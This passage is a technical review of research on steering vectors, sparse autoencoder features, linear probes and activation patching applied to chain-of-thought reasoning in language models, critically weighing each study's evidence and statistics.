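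Steering vectors have had smaller effects on models that already write out their reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoder features while it wrote its steps. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.33% to 62.67%, and the outputs grew longer. The percentages match 181 and 188 correct answers out of 300, which would be a difference of seven problems. He and colleagues likewise found little benefit from strengthening their feature under a chain-of-thought prompt. The 8B Llama model gained 4.8 points on GSM8K and the 70B model gained 0.4. We would expect such small gains if a feature starts written reasoning but has little effect on its quality.

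The one large exception was on the logic puzzles, where steering raised the smaller Gemma model's chain-of-thought score from 50.0% to 80.8%. Without steering, the model had scored lower with chain-of-thought than when answering directly (59.6%), so steering may have fixed a problem with that particular prompt.

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction for successful reasoning rather than for writing steps. They compared a model's activations on problems it solved with its activations on problems it got wrong or, in another version, on strings of 75 random characters. They then took the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. Adding it at the middle layer modestly improved performance in Mistral 7B and small Pythia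 models.

Højer and colleagues improved accuracy on GSM8K by subtracting the vector. A principal component has no natural sign, so they had to learn from the results whether to add or subtract it. A vector from simple deduction questions improved GSM8K accuracy almost as much as one from GSM8K itself. They take this as a sign that the vectors capture something common to reasoning tasks. But with random characters as the contrast, that common element could be as basic as the difference between meaningful text and gibberish.

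### Can base models already reason?

A stronger claim about dormant ability concerns base models, which have been trained only to continue text. Wang, Ma and Xu, in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, consider adding a fixed vector too rigid and unconstrained for this purpose, and optimize the model's hidden states instead. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, still used steering vectors, but used a second model to select among them. This was a "thinking model", one trained to write long reasoning before it answers. They conclude that base models already have the ability to reason and that thinking models learn when to use it.

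The researchers first collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning from thinking models. They used sparse autoencoders with 5 to 50 features to sort the sentences by type of reasoning step, and found that 10 to 20 types described them reasonably well. For each type, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to continue as the thinking model did. They also trained a "bias vector" on randomly chosen stretches of reasoning to capture overall style, such as writing in the first person.

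The base model then solved problems while the thinking model processed the same text. At each token, the experimenters used the thinking model's activations to determine what type of step should come next, and added the matching vector to the base model's activations. They tried the vector at several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the thinking model gave the highest probability. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the thinking model, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 63.4% to 84.4%. QwQ-32B scored 86.4%, so steering closed 91% of the gap between the two models while affecting 12% of the tokens.

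Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills that the base model already has. Their own controls suggest a smaller role for timing. The bias vector, a general push towards the style of a thinking model, raised accuracy by thirteen points to 76.8% on its own, which is almost two thirds of the total gain. Choosing the type of step at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the trained vectors for each type with random ones gave 77.2%. Using the right vector at the right time therefore added about seven points. The bias vector's effect resembles that of the single Llama feature, although the bias vector acts during the whole output.

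The thinking model may also have supplied more than timing, because it had read each problem and picked among candidate tokens. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to hold the answers to hundreds of problems, but this argument doesn't account for the thinking model's choices. If it chose from eight candidates at 60 points in a solution, its choices could convey up to 180 bits, whereas a three-digit answer needs about 10. Nothing suggests that the choices encoded answers, and random vectors did hardly better than the bias vector alone, which is some evidence that selection by itself adds little. Selection could still matter more when the candidates are good, which could be tested by having the thinking model choose among ordinary samples from the unsteered base model.

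The results also varied greatly between pairs of models. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MATH problems rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%, while its thinking counterpart, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8%. Qwen2.5-32B appears twice in the results, with starting scores of 59.4% and 63.4%, so differences of a few points may not mean much. On GSM8K, its distilled counterpart was only 2.2 points better before steering, so the fact that steering closed 82% of that gap is almost meaningless.

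In the study's 2026 revision, which separates the two kinds of training, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning but only 11% for distilled models. The first version suggested that distillation, too, might mainly teach models when to use skills they already have. The 11% figure makes that unlikely, or at least shows that these vectors can't bring out most of what distilled models do. Distilled models learn from text written by a much larger model, and that text may well contain methods their base models never had.

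## Signals that accompany reasoning without driving it

He and colleagues found their features by comparing chain-of-thought prompts with direct prompts, which also differ in wording. A direction found this way may track reasoning itself, or words and formats that usually accompany it. In either case, steering along the direction may or may not change how the model reasons. It is easy to mistake evidence of one property for evidence of another.

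### Features that respond to a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that a comparison of this kind had picked out. They took 64-token pieces of written reasoning from two collections and of ordinary web text, and recorded each feature's highest activity in each piece. They then kept the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text. They measured this with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups.

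Many of these features were weak signals of reasoning. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, the researchers selected features by how often they ranked a random piece of reasoning above a random piece of ordinary text. The selected features did so about 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried three single tokens, two pairs or one triple, and sometimes added the words that usually come before them. In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features by a d of at least 0.2, although a feature that tracks reasoning should hardly respond to them. Over all 22 configurations, including other models and other ways of selecting features, the range was 43% to 96%.

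These shares include small effects. Only 23% to 66% of the features in the main combinations showed a large effect (a d of 0.8 or more), and in two Gemma 2 models the share was at most 8%. The test also compares ordinary text with and without the inserted words, so a feature can count as driven by words even if it stays well below its usual level on reasoning text.

A feature that responds to a phrase may still represent something about reasoning. Reasoning is likely to follow "Let me reconsider", so a feature that represents upcoming reasoning should become active there too. Inserting words can't distinguish such a feature from one that represents the phrase itself.

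Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test the features that the insertions did not affect. In up to ten rounds per feature, it guessed what the feature responded to and wrote counterexamples. These were either texts without reasoning that raised the feature above half its highest activity, or paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but lowered the activity below a twentieth of the highest. None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

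This standard is very strict, because a capable model with ten attempts and feedback on each might find counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the same search on features with well-established meanings would show how much the result depends on the test. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features, since information about reasoning could be spread over many.

### Why an autoencoder might favour words

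Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might pick up words rather than reasoning. They write an activation during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, with an average of zero, and is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions so that its squared length averages 1.

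The autoencoder is assumed to know all k directions, which form the columns of W. It chooses the list z that minimizes

‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₖ|)

The solution reduces the size of each entry by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps a value of a − λ/2, as long as a is larger than λ/2. For the remaining entries, the theorem states that

E[z₂² + … + zₖ²] ≤ b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u,  with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

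The varying part of the activation is thus lost exponentially fast as the number of directions it covers grows. For example, if a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, every entry shrinks by 0.25, which leaves the cue at 0.75. If the varying part covers four directions, its entries are typically about 0.5, and about 42% of its squared length survives. If it covers 100, they are typically about 0.1, and only 0.2% survives.

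The proof holds, but it assumes that g averages to zero, meaning that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. The mathematics does not require v₁ to stand for a word, and an internal signal that was the same whenever the model reasoned would survive just as easily. The theorem explains why an autoencoder would keep something constant and lose the varying content of the reasoning, but it does not show whether the constant part is a word or a signal that starts the reasoning. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders learn.

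### What activates a feature and what the feature does

In a small steering study, Ma and colleagues raised three of their top features in Gemma 3 12B, each by twice its highest activity. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On AIME it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two features and stayed the same for the third. Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in their abstract, but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% that guessing would give, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. We can learn little about what the features do at lower strengths from a single strength high enough to damage the output.

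Knowing what activates a feature does not tell researchers what raising it will do. An autoencoder computes a feature's activity with one set of weights, a row of the matrix E, and writes the feature back into the activation with another, a column of the matrix D. A feature could activate on the word "wait" and still make the model start a new approach when researchers raise it.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compared the two kinds of evidence. They selected some features using ReasonScore, a measure that Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) introduced in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, which favours features that are active around words such as "wait" and "maybe". They selected others for raising the probability of such words. Of the features chosen by activity, 33% could steer the reasoning strategy of an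 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 27% could steer that of Qwen3-8B. Of those chosen by their effect on the output, 61% could steer the Llama model and 52% could steer Qwen3-8B.

He et al. recorded both which prompts activated their Llama feature and what happened when they raised it. If the insertion test showed that the feature responds to words, that would weaken only the claim that it represents a reasoning mode, because raising the feature could still make a model start reasoning in writing.

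### Probes that recognize the task

The format of a task can mislead researchers just as words can. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, 750 questions from three benchmarks. These were meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation), respectively. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 classified the questions by reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

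All the deductive questions came from one benchmark, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from the third. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%. The two probes had the same task, so neither result shows that the model represents types of reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove three format variables from the activations: the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

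That drop was practically guaranteed. Regressing on the benchmark subtracts the benchmark's average from each of its activations. Suppose the model had a signal for reasoning type, with a value of 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Subtracting the averages would turn all three values into 0. Once the groups have equal averages, the best linear probe of this kind gives every entry zero weight and can only guess. The procedure would therefore remove a real signal for reasoning type along with the format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it may do so, and suggest that future work remove only the number of options and the response length.

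Their other controls are not decisive either. When they compared only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. But these benchmarks also differ in subject and vocabulary. A separate classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which they take as a sign that this number helps. A working classifier should have scored 66.7% by identifying the abductive questions, the only ones with two options, and guessing between the other two types.

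They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, and they take this as evidence that the model reasons in largely the same way whichever type is intended. But 42.5% is above chance, and similarity to a short description is a crude measure of how a model reasons.

In the steering test, the model retried questions it had got wrong, with the difference between its average activations for two reasoning types added. It answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

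This test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect. With 20 random directions, the targeted one would have had to beat them all to reach a p-value below 0.05. The random directions were still a useful control, since the 40% result would have looked like a success without them. They corrected almost a third of the wrong answers, perhaps because the model was choosing among only two or four options.

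When researchers take each type of reasoning from a different benchmark, they can't tell whether a probe has learned to detect the type of reasoning or the benchmark. The study doesn't show that the model lacks separate representations for different types of reasoning. Testing that would require questions with the same format and vocabulary that differ only in the reasoning they need. He and colleagues avoided differences between benchmarks by using the same arithmetic problems under both prompts, which leaves only the prompts' wording as a possible confound.

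### Reading correctness without controlling it

Even a signal that tracks reasoning may not control it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would make a model reason correctly. They trained a small transformer, with 3 million parameters, on a number puzzle called ChainSearch, in which the model has to combine six numbers using the four basic arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model writes out its search step by step, and when it abandons an approach, it writes a marker and returns to an earlier state.

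For example, to reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. Because the rules are simple, a program can check after each step whether the target can still be reached. The paper's example of a dead end is wrong, however. It states that after 6 × 75 = 450 the model can't reach 425 with the remaining 3, 10, 10 and 50, but 3 × 10 = 30, 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 30 − 5 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. The mistake may be confined to the example, and it doesn't affect the main results on final answers, which require only checking whether an expression equals the target.

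Nwadike and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the model's final answer would be right, and tested them on 16,114 solutions. The probes did better than chance early in the search and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. This means the probes would score a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

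They then steered the model along three kinds of direction: the weights of the probes, differences in means between successes and failures, and vectors trained to make correct final answers more likely. No method reliably improved the answers. The tests used 256 problems and varied the number of attention heads steered. At best, the difference in means corrected five answers and spoiled four, and the trained vector corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 heads along the probe directions corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering at more points in the search changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

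The vectors changed how much the model wrote, how often it backtracked and whether its final expression was well formed, but varying the layer, strength and sign did not reliably improve its answers. Steering can only correct answers that the model gets wrong without it, so the counts would be less informative if the model already solved nearly every problem. But the vectors also spoiled about as many answers as they corrected, and a lack of room for improvement can't explain that.

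A probe can read correctness from a direction that doesn't control it, for several reasons. Towards the end of a search, the model has usually written down whether it reached the target. The activations then reflect a result that has already been decided, and changing them can't alter the earlier steps. Early in the search, the probe may pick up how easy the problem is. The model will probably solve a problem that has many solutions, but adding the vector for "easy" to a hard problem doesn't create more solutions. Finally, a probe looks for any pattern that predicts the outcome, so it may find a direction that later layers don't use.

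The vector trained to make correct answers more likely is the most informative failure, because the researchers chose it for its effect rather than for what it tracks. Training the vector raised the probability of a correct final expression, but it did not reliably help when the model wrote a new solution. This result comes from a tiny model trained on one task, so it may not hold for larger models. It agrees with *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where steering along a direction from which errors could be read improved larger models only slightly.

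### Steering the length of reasoning

The length of a chain of thought is easier to control. Sheng and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from just before the model starts to reason. On MATH problems, the probe's predictions of the number of reasoning tokens correlated at 0.84 with the actual number. They conclude that models plan the length in advance. But a probe that only detected hard questions would also predict longer reasoning for them, even if the model had planned nothing.

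Their steering results are better evidence that the direction matters, since subtracting it shortened the reasoning. They also found a simple way this could work. Models of this kind write a special marker when they finish reasoning. Subtracting the direction made this marker more likely and adding the direction made it less likely, with a much larger effect than on randomly chosen tokens. A small, constant change in the probability of one token can make a large difference to length. For example, a model with a 1% chance of stopping after each sentence would write 100 sentences on average, and lowering the chance to 0.8% would raise the average to 125.

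Changing the length of the reasoning has little effect on accuracy unless the reasoning becomes too short. Adding the direction helped the 14-billion-parameter model most, raising its accuracy by 5.83 percentage points on AIME but by less than one point on each of two larger problem sets. On easy questions, the researchers could shorten the reasoning considerably without losing accuracy.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S³-CoT*, found a length direction in four models by comparing prompts that ask for long and short reasoning. Weak steering hardly changed the length, and steering that was too strong made the text collapse into repetition. Intermediate strengths produced solutions of several lengths, but the answers did not always agree, so they kept only the problems on which they did. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passed this filter on 5,655 of 6,838 problems,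 but Llama 3 8B passed on only 517. Controlling length is therefore not enough to control the answer, though these figures don't measure how often the answers would have varied without steering.

### Steering strategies such as backtracking

Fang and colleagues steered a model's next reasoning step toward one of five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking a result by another method, and exploring a hypothesis. For each strategy, they looked for autoencoder features that raise the probability of words typical of it. This left 143 of 65,536 features in the Llama model and 357 in Qwen3-8B. They then raised these features on 50 AIME solutions and kept the ones that most often produced the intended strategy.

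In the final test, Fang and colleagues steered the model for 512 tokens in the middle of a solution. Three language models voted on whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. These are the average success rates over both models and all five strategies:

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Making typical words more likely | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% |
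| Vector from contrasting examples | 62% | 72% |
| Autoencoder feature | 76% | 87% |

For backtracking on AIME, the autoencoder features succeeded in 69% of cases in the Llama model and 78% in Qwen. The judges compared two texts, so a method with no effect could still win some comparisons. The table doesn't include results for random features, which would show how often this happens.

Fang and colleagues argue that the features represent strategies rather than words, because making the typical words more likely worked much less well. In one example, this made the model write "another" but keep testing values as before, while the feature made it try a different approach. However, their main experiments steered the last layer. No attention or MLP layers remain to process a vector added to the residual stream after that layer, so it can only change the probabilities of the next token, though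 across the whole vocabulary instead of a short list of words. Any change of strategy in these experiments must therefore have come through the words the model wrote. Features in some earlier layers worked about as well, and those could also affect the computation in other ways.

Controlling the strategy usually did not produce a correct answer. Fang and colleagues took solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, made the model continue, and used a trained classifier to choose a strategy for each problem. This corrected 24% to 33% of the wrong answers on MATH, 12% on GPQA and 6% to 14% on AIME. On average, this was 7 points better than adding the word "wait" and letting the model continue without steering. They describe this as an improvement in accuracy, but they measured it only on answers that were already wrong, so the gain in overall accuracy would be smaller. Steering could also make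 correct answers wrong.

Galichin and colleagues report larger gains for single features in the same Llama model. They picked 200 features with ReasonScore, judged that 46 of them represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection, and tested those 46 on 500 MATH problems. Nine features improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then tested the nine best features, and one that shortened the output, on other benchmarks.

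One feature raised accuracy on AIME from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems on a 30-problem test. This was the best result from ten features, and a gain that size could be partly luck. The study reports no comparison with random features. The same feature slightly shortened the reasoning, from 12,400 tokens to 12,000. The feature that lengthened reasoning most, by 20.5% on MATH, raised accuracy there by only 0.8 points. The abstract reports that 20.5% alongside a gain of 2.2 points, but that gain came from a different feature, which lengthened the reasoning by about 5%. These results do not support a simple link between longer reasoning and better answers.

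### Why correctness is harder to steer

The start, length and style of reasoning seem easier to steer than its correctness. The best evidence comes from studies that measured both in the same model. Fang and colleagues could usually produce the strategy they wanted, but corrected far fewer answers. Nwadike and colleagues changed how much their model wrote and how often it backtracked without making it more successful.

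One likely reason is that a steering vector is normally the same for every problem. The word "Let" can begin a solution to almost any problem, making the closing marker less likely lengthens any chain, and "Alternatively" can introduce a new approach to any topic. But the right next step depends on the problem. Multiplying 10 by 50 helps if the target is 425 but may be useless for another target, so a vector that always makes the same tokens more likely can't help with both.

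It also takes fewer changes to start or prolong reasoning than to make it correct. A single token can determine whether a model begins to write out its working. But a solution with ten dependent steps, each right 95% of the time, is right only about 60% of the time, and making one step perfect raises this only to 63%. The standard of success also differs, because many more texts count as backtracking than as a correct answer.

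A fixed vector could still improve correctness by strengthening a general process, such as checking, that produces different words for each problem. Phan and colleagues' critique vector helped models recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, though the models could often recover without steering. Zhao and colleagues' vector helped a model use a correct check that it had ignored, so the right numbers were already in the text. Steering may therefore make a model rely more on what it already has, but a model that lacks the right step gains nothing from it. The ChainSearch model may have had no general checking ability for a vector to strengthen.

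Vectors that vary with the problem might do better. Venhoff and colleagues used vectors that changed from token to token, and these made a base model more accurate, but a second model helped choose them.

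## Whether reasoning can change while the text does not

When steering changes both a model's written reasoning and its answer, the new text may have caused the new answer. To show that steering changed unwritten reasoning, researchers have to rule this out, and they have tried three ways of doing so.

If the answer changes while every written step stays the same, the cause must lie in the activations. That cause may not be reasoning, though, because the model could be giving more weight to a number already written in one of the steps.

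Steering can change a model's accuracy while its output keeps the same length and general form. This is weak evidence that reasoning can change while the text does not, because two solutions of equal length can differ in the one digit that decides the answer.

If the model solved a problem that takes several dependent steps while writing little more than the answer, this would be the most direct sign of reasoning in the activations, as long as the intervention did not supply the answer.

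### Fixed text

Zhao and colleagues kept the text fixed when they steered a finished step. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also kept it fixed in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, when they tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations. They gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and, in some runs, added a concept vector to the activation of one token. The model had to name that token's label or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the first output position, so the model had not yet written any text it could use as evidence.

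Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, the models named the right token in 44% to 66% of cases, while guessing would be right in 10%. With random vectors of equal size, accuracy was below chance. The researchers tested only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for a typical concept. Llama 3.1 8B also gave many false alarms. With digit labels in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the runs where nothing had changed.

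With shuffled labels, the model has to find the altered token and then look up its label, so it does some computation without producing any text. But most mathematics problems need far more than two operations.

Activations can also hold content unrelated to the text. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey told Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' activations on the sentence represented the word more strongly than when the prompt told them not to think about it. Both prompts contained the word, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. No answer depended on the word, so the experiment shows that a model can represent something unrelated to what it is writing, but not that the model can reason about it.

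In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tried to move features of step-by-step reasoning into a run without it. They gave two small base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, GSM8K problems either alone or after three worked examples. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent the last prompt token's layer 2 activation as features, then copied 2 to 128 feature values from the run with examples into the run without them. This raised the log-probability of the correct answer in the larger model but did not reliably help the smaller one.

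A higher log-probability for the correct answer does not mean that the model solved the problem. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the model's confidence in correct answers rose from 1.2 to 4.3. If these figures are in natural logarithms, the answer became about 22 times as likely, but an answer that started with a chance of one in a million would still have a chance of only 22 in a million. The worked examples also signal that a solution with numbers should follow, so the copied features may have made all numbers more likely, including wrong ones. Measuring the probability of some wrong answers would test this.

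Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many features. A simpler explanation may be that they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so feature 17 in one need not correspond to feature 17 in the other. If the experiment copied values between the autoencoders by feature number, ranking features by how much they differed would mean little.

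### Matched text

There is little evidence on whether reasoning can change while the text does not. When He and colleagues suppressed features in Qwen3-4B, accuracy collapsed while the outputs stayed as long as before, but general damage to the model could have the same effect. A gain in accuracy would be more convincing. One of Galichin and colleagues' features raised a model's AIME score by four problems while slightly shortening its reasoning, but the wording may also have changed.

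Researchers could give a steered model's written reasoning to the unsteered model to help determine whether the text explains a change in the answer. Suppose the steered model writes 48/2 = 26 where the unsteered model writes 24. If the unsteered model gives the same wrong answer after reading the steered model's reasoning, the text is enough to explain the change. If it gives the right answer, steering probably also affected something that the text doesn't show.

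### A separate direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) make the most ambitious claim about reasoning with almost no text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, they report that, for most questions, changing a single activation leads a model to the right answer more often than a chain of thought does, while the model writes about a tenth as much text.

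The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For each question, they had the model write a chain of thought and saved the activation of every token in it. They then gave the model the same question with a direct prompt and replaced the activation of the last prompt token with one of the saved activations. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They repeated this for every token in the chain, about 185 per question for Llama.

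Let c⁺ be the average of a question's recovering activations and c⁻ the average of its failed ones. The direction for that question is

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then rotated the activation z of the last prompt token until it pointed along d, keeping its length:

z′ = ‖z‖ d / ‖d‖

For example, if c⁺ = (4, 2) and c⁻ = (2, 4), then d = (3, 0). An activation z = (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), which keeps the original length but none of the original direction. Ordinary steering instead adds a vector to the existing activation. Mehrafarin and Konstas describe the full rotation as a patch of matched length. They made the change once, before the model wrote anything.

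| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Question's own direction (tokens written) | Direction averaged over the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean Expressions (true or false) | 58% | 84% | 100% (3) | 54% |
| Web of Lies (yes or no) | 51% | 92% | 92% (6) | 48% |
| Object Counting (number) | 41% | 80% | 89% (11) | 40% |
| GSM8K (number) | 9% | 85% | 86% (39) | 32% |
| Multistep Arithmetic (number) | 0% | 66% | 82% (55) | 48% |
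| Mean of all 25 tasks | 46% | 69% | 85% (19) | 46% |

The chains of thought averaged 197 tokens. In Qwen, the directions raised mean accuracy from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for chain of thought. The steered model again wrote about 19 tokens. The directions also produced correct answers to 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong under both prompts, and to 70% of those that Qwen had got wrong.

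Most of the gain does not depend on the contrast between the two averages. Rotating towards c⁺ alone gave 80% in Llama, and rotating towards c⁻ gave 9%.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a linear probe to distinguish recovering activations from failed ones. In Llama, it ranked a random recovering activation above a random failed one 84% of the time, and comparisons between activations at the same position in the chain showed that it didn't rely on position alone. But a patch also counts as failed if the model gives no readable answer, so the probe may partly detect whether an activation leads to any answer. That would fit its weakest result, 52% on Causal Judgement in Qwen. This task has only two possible answers, and 45% of the patches succeeded, so probably few of the failures lacked a readable answer.

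### Sorting by the correct answer

The researchers used the correct answer to sort the activations, so the directions depend on it. On two-option questions, this could produce a perfect score without any reasoning. Suppose half the activations push the model towards "yes" and half towards "no", whatever the question. If the correct answer is "yes", all the activations that push towards "yes" go into the recovering group, so their average also pushes towards "yes". The direction then produces the right answer even though none of the activations contained information about the problem.

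This account also predicts that the average of the failed activations will do worse than guessing. In Llama it scored 7% on Boolean Expressions, where guessing would score 50%, though some of those failures may be missing answers, not wrong ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas treat the failed average as a matched control because it comes from the same chain. But they selected those activations for failing, so the low score doesn't show how an unsorted average would do.

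Of the 25 tasks, 16 are multiple choice, six have two possible answers, and only three ask for a number. This also makes the corrected answers less surprising. If a model has picked the wrong one of two options under both prompts, sorting by the correct answer leads to the other option. The 64% and 70% are totals over all tasks, so they don't show how many corrections were of this kind.

The average success rate of single patches shows how much the selection contributes. In Llama, only 17% of the saved activations led to the right answer, compared with 46% for the direct prompt without a patch, so patching in one at random would lower the model's accuracy. The comparison with chain of thought is also uneven, because the chain gets one attempt while the direction draws on about 185 attempts already graded as right or wrong. Letting the model write several chains and keeping the correct one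 would raise its score too. The 19-token count also excludes the chain of thought that the researchers needed to build the direction.

As a control, experimenters could repeat the procedure with a wrong option chosen in advance, sorting the activations by whether they lead to that option and rotating towards the resulting direction. If the model then gave the wrong option about as often as it now gives the right one, the method would be a way of choosing answers rather than solving problems. Mehrafarin and Konstas did not run this control or one with random directions.

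The position of the layers also suggests that the activation contains an answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas intervened at layer 29 of 32 in Llama and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen. If they numbered the layers from 1, as in their previous work, three layers remained in each model. In Qwen, rotating towards the recovering average gave 82% at layer 25 and 85% at layer 27, with one layer left. Web of Lies asks whether the last person in a chain of claims about who is lying tells the truth. One to three layers can do very little of the reasoning through such a chain before the first token. If the model answers almost at once, the activation must already contain most of what determines the answer.

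The saved activations come from a run in which the model wrote out its steps, and by the end of the chain they reflect what those steps concluded. Patching may therefore carry the result of written reasoning into a run that doesn't show that reasoning.

Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that they used the correct answers, and present the result as showing what a single activation can achieve. But when the answer is one token, we should expect some late activation to make the model write it. Finding the direction without the answer would be much more informative. They tried to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt. A better predictor might succeed, but so far there is no way to find these directions for a new question.

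### Starting to write on arithmetic problems

Arithmetic is a better test because a model is unlikely to guess the exact number by chance. The gains there were large, but the model also wrote enough text for a compact solution. With a separate steering direction for each question, Llama wrote 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on Multistep Arithmetic. In one example, it worked out the brackets, the multiplication and the final sum on separate lines. These results therefore don't show a model solving problems with almost no text.

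Directions averaged over a whole task also improved arithmetic scores. Llama went from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on Multistep Arithmetic. Losses on other tasks cancelled out these gains. On Ruin Names, for example, where the model has to pick a humorous misspelling, its score fell from 71% to 42%. An averaged direction can't contain the answer to each problem, but it can make a model start writing steps, as He and colleagues' single feature did in the same Llama model.

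Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had already applied the patching method to GSM8K in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They found that for 99.5% of the questions, at least one activation from Llama's chain of thought led to the right answer when patched into the direct run. They conclude that the activations often contain enough information to solve the task.

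The 99.5% is less impressive given the number of attempts. Patching a chain of about 170 tokens at half of Llama's layers gives more than 2,700 attempts per question. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 99.6% of questions. A more useful measure is the success rate of individual patches, which was about 20% in the early layers and 30% in the middle and late ones, well above the 8.7% that Llama scored under the direct prompt.

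The gain came almost entirely from patches that made the model write:

| Llama's output after a patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 62.5% |
| Equations with little text | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it did barely better than it had without a patch. This suggests that the activations mainly caused the model to write out reasoning, which then solved the problem. However, the comparison between types of output is not controlled, because each patch affects both the form and content of the output. Patches from number tokens also did worse than those from words even when both led to full reasoning, so the activation's content matters too.

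The best activations also came too early in the chain to contain a solution the model had already written out. Patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded 33.6% of the time, and those from the last quarter 22.0%. When the model could write enough tokens, the best single location in the first quarter worked for 71% to 80% of the questions, and no location in the later quarters worked for more than 24%. When it could write fewer than 25 tokens, late activations did best, probably because some of them contained the finished answer, but the researchers had to search at least 50 locations to find enough that worked.

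Mehrafarin and colleagues did test random vectors in this study. In about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions, they replaced the activation with a random vector of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still worked. Most of the effect therefore depends on what the activation contains. But a random vector can't contain the solution to a word problem, so something else must explain the 20.7%. Easy questions contribute more successful patches and may account for part of it. Random vectors may also disrupt the instruction to answer at once, causing the model to fall back on writing out its steps.

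### Models trained to reason in continuous states

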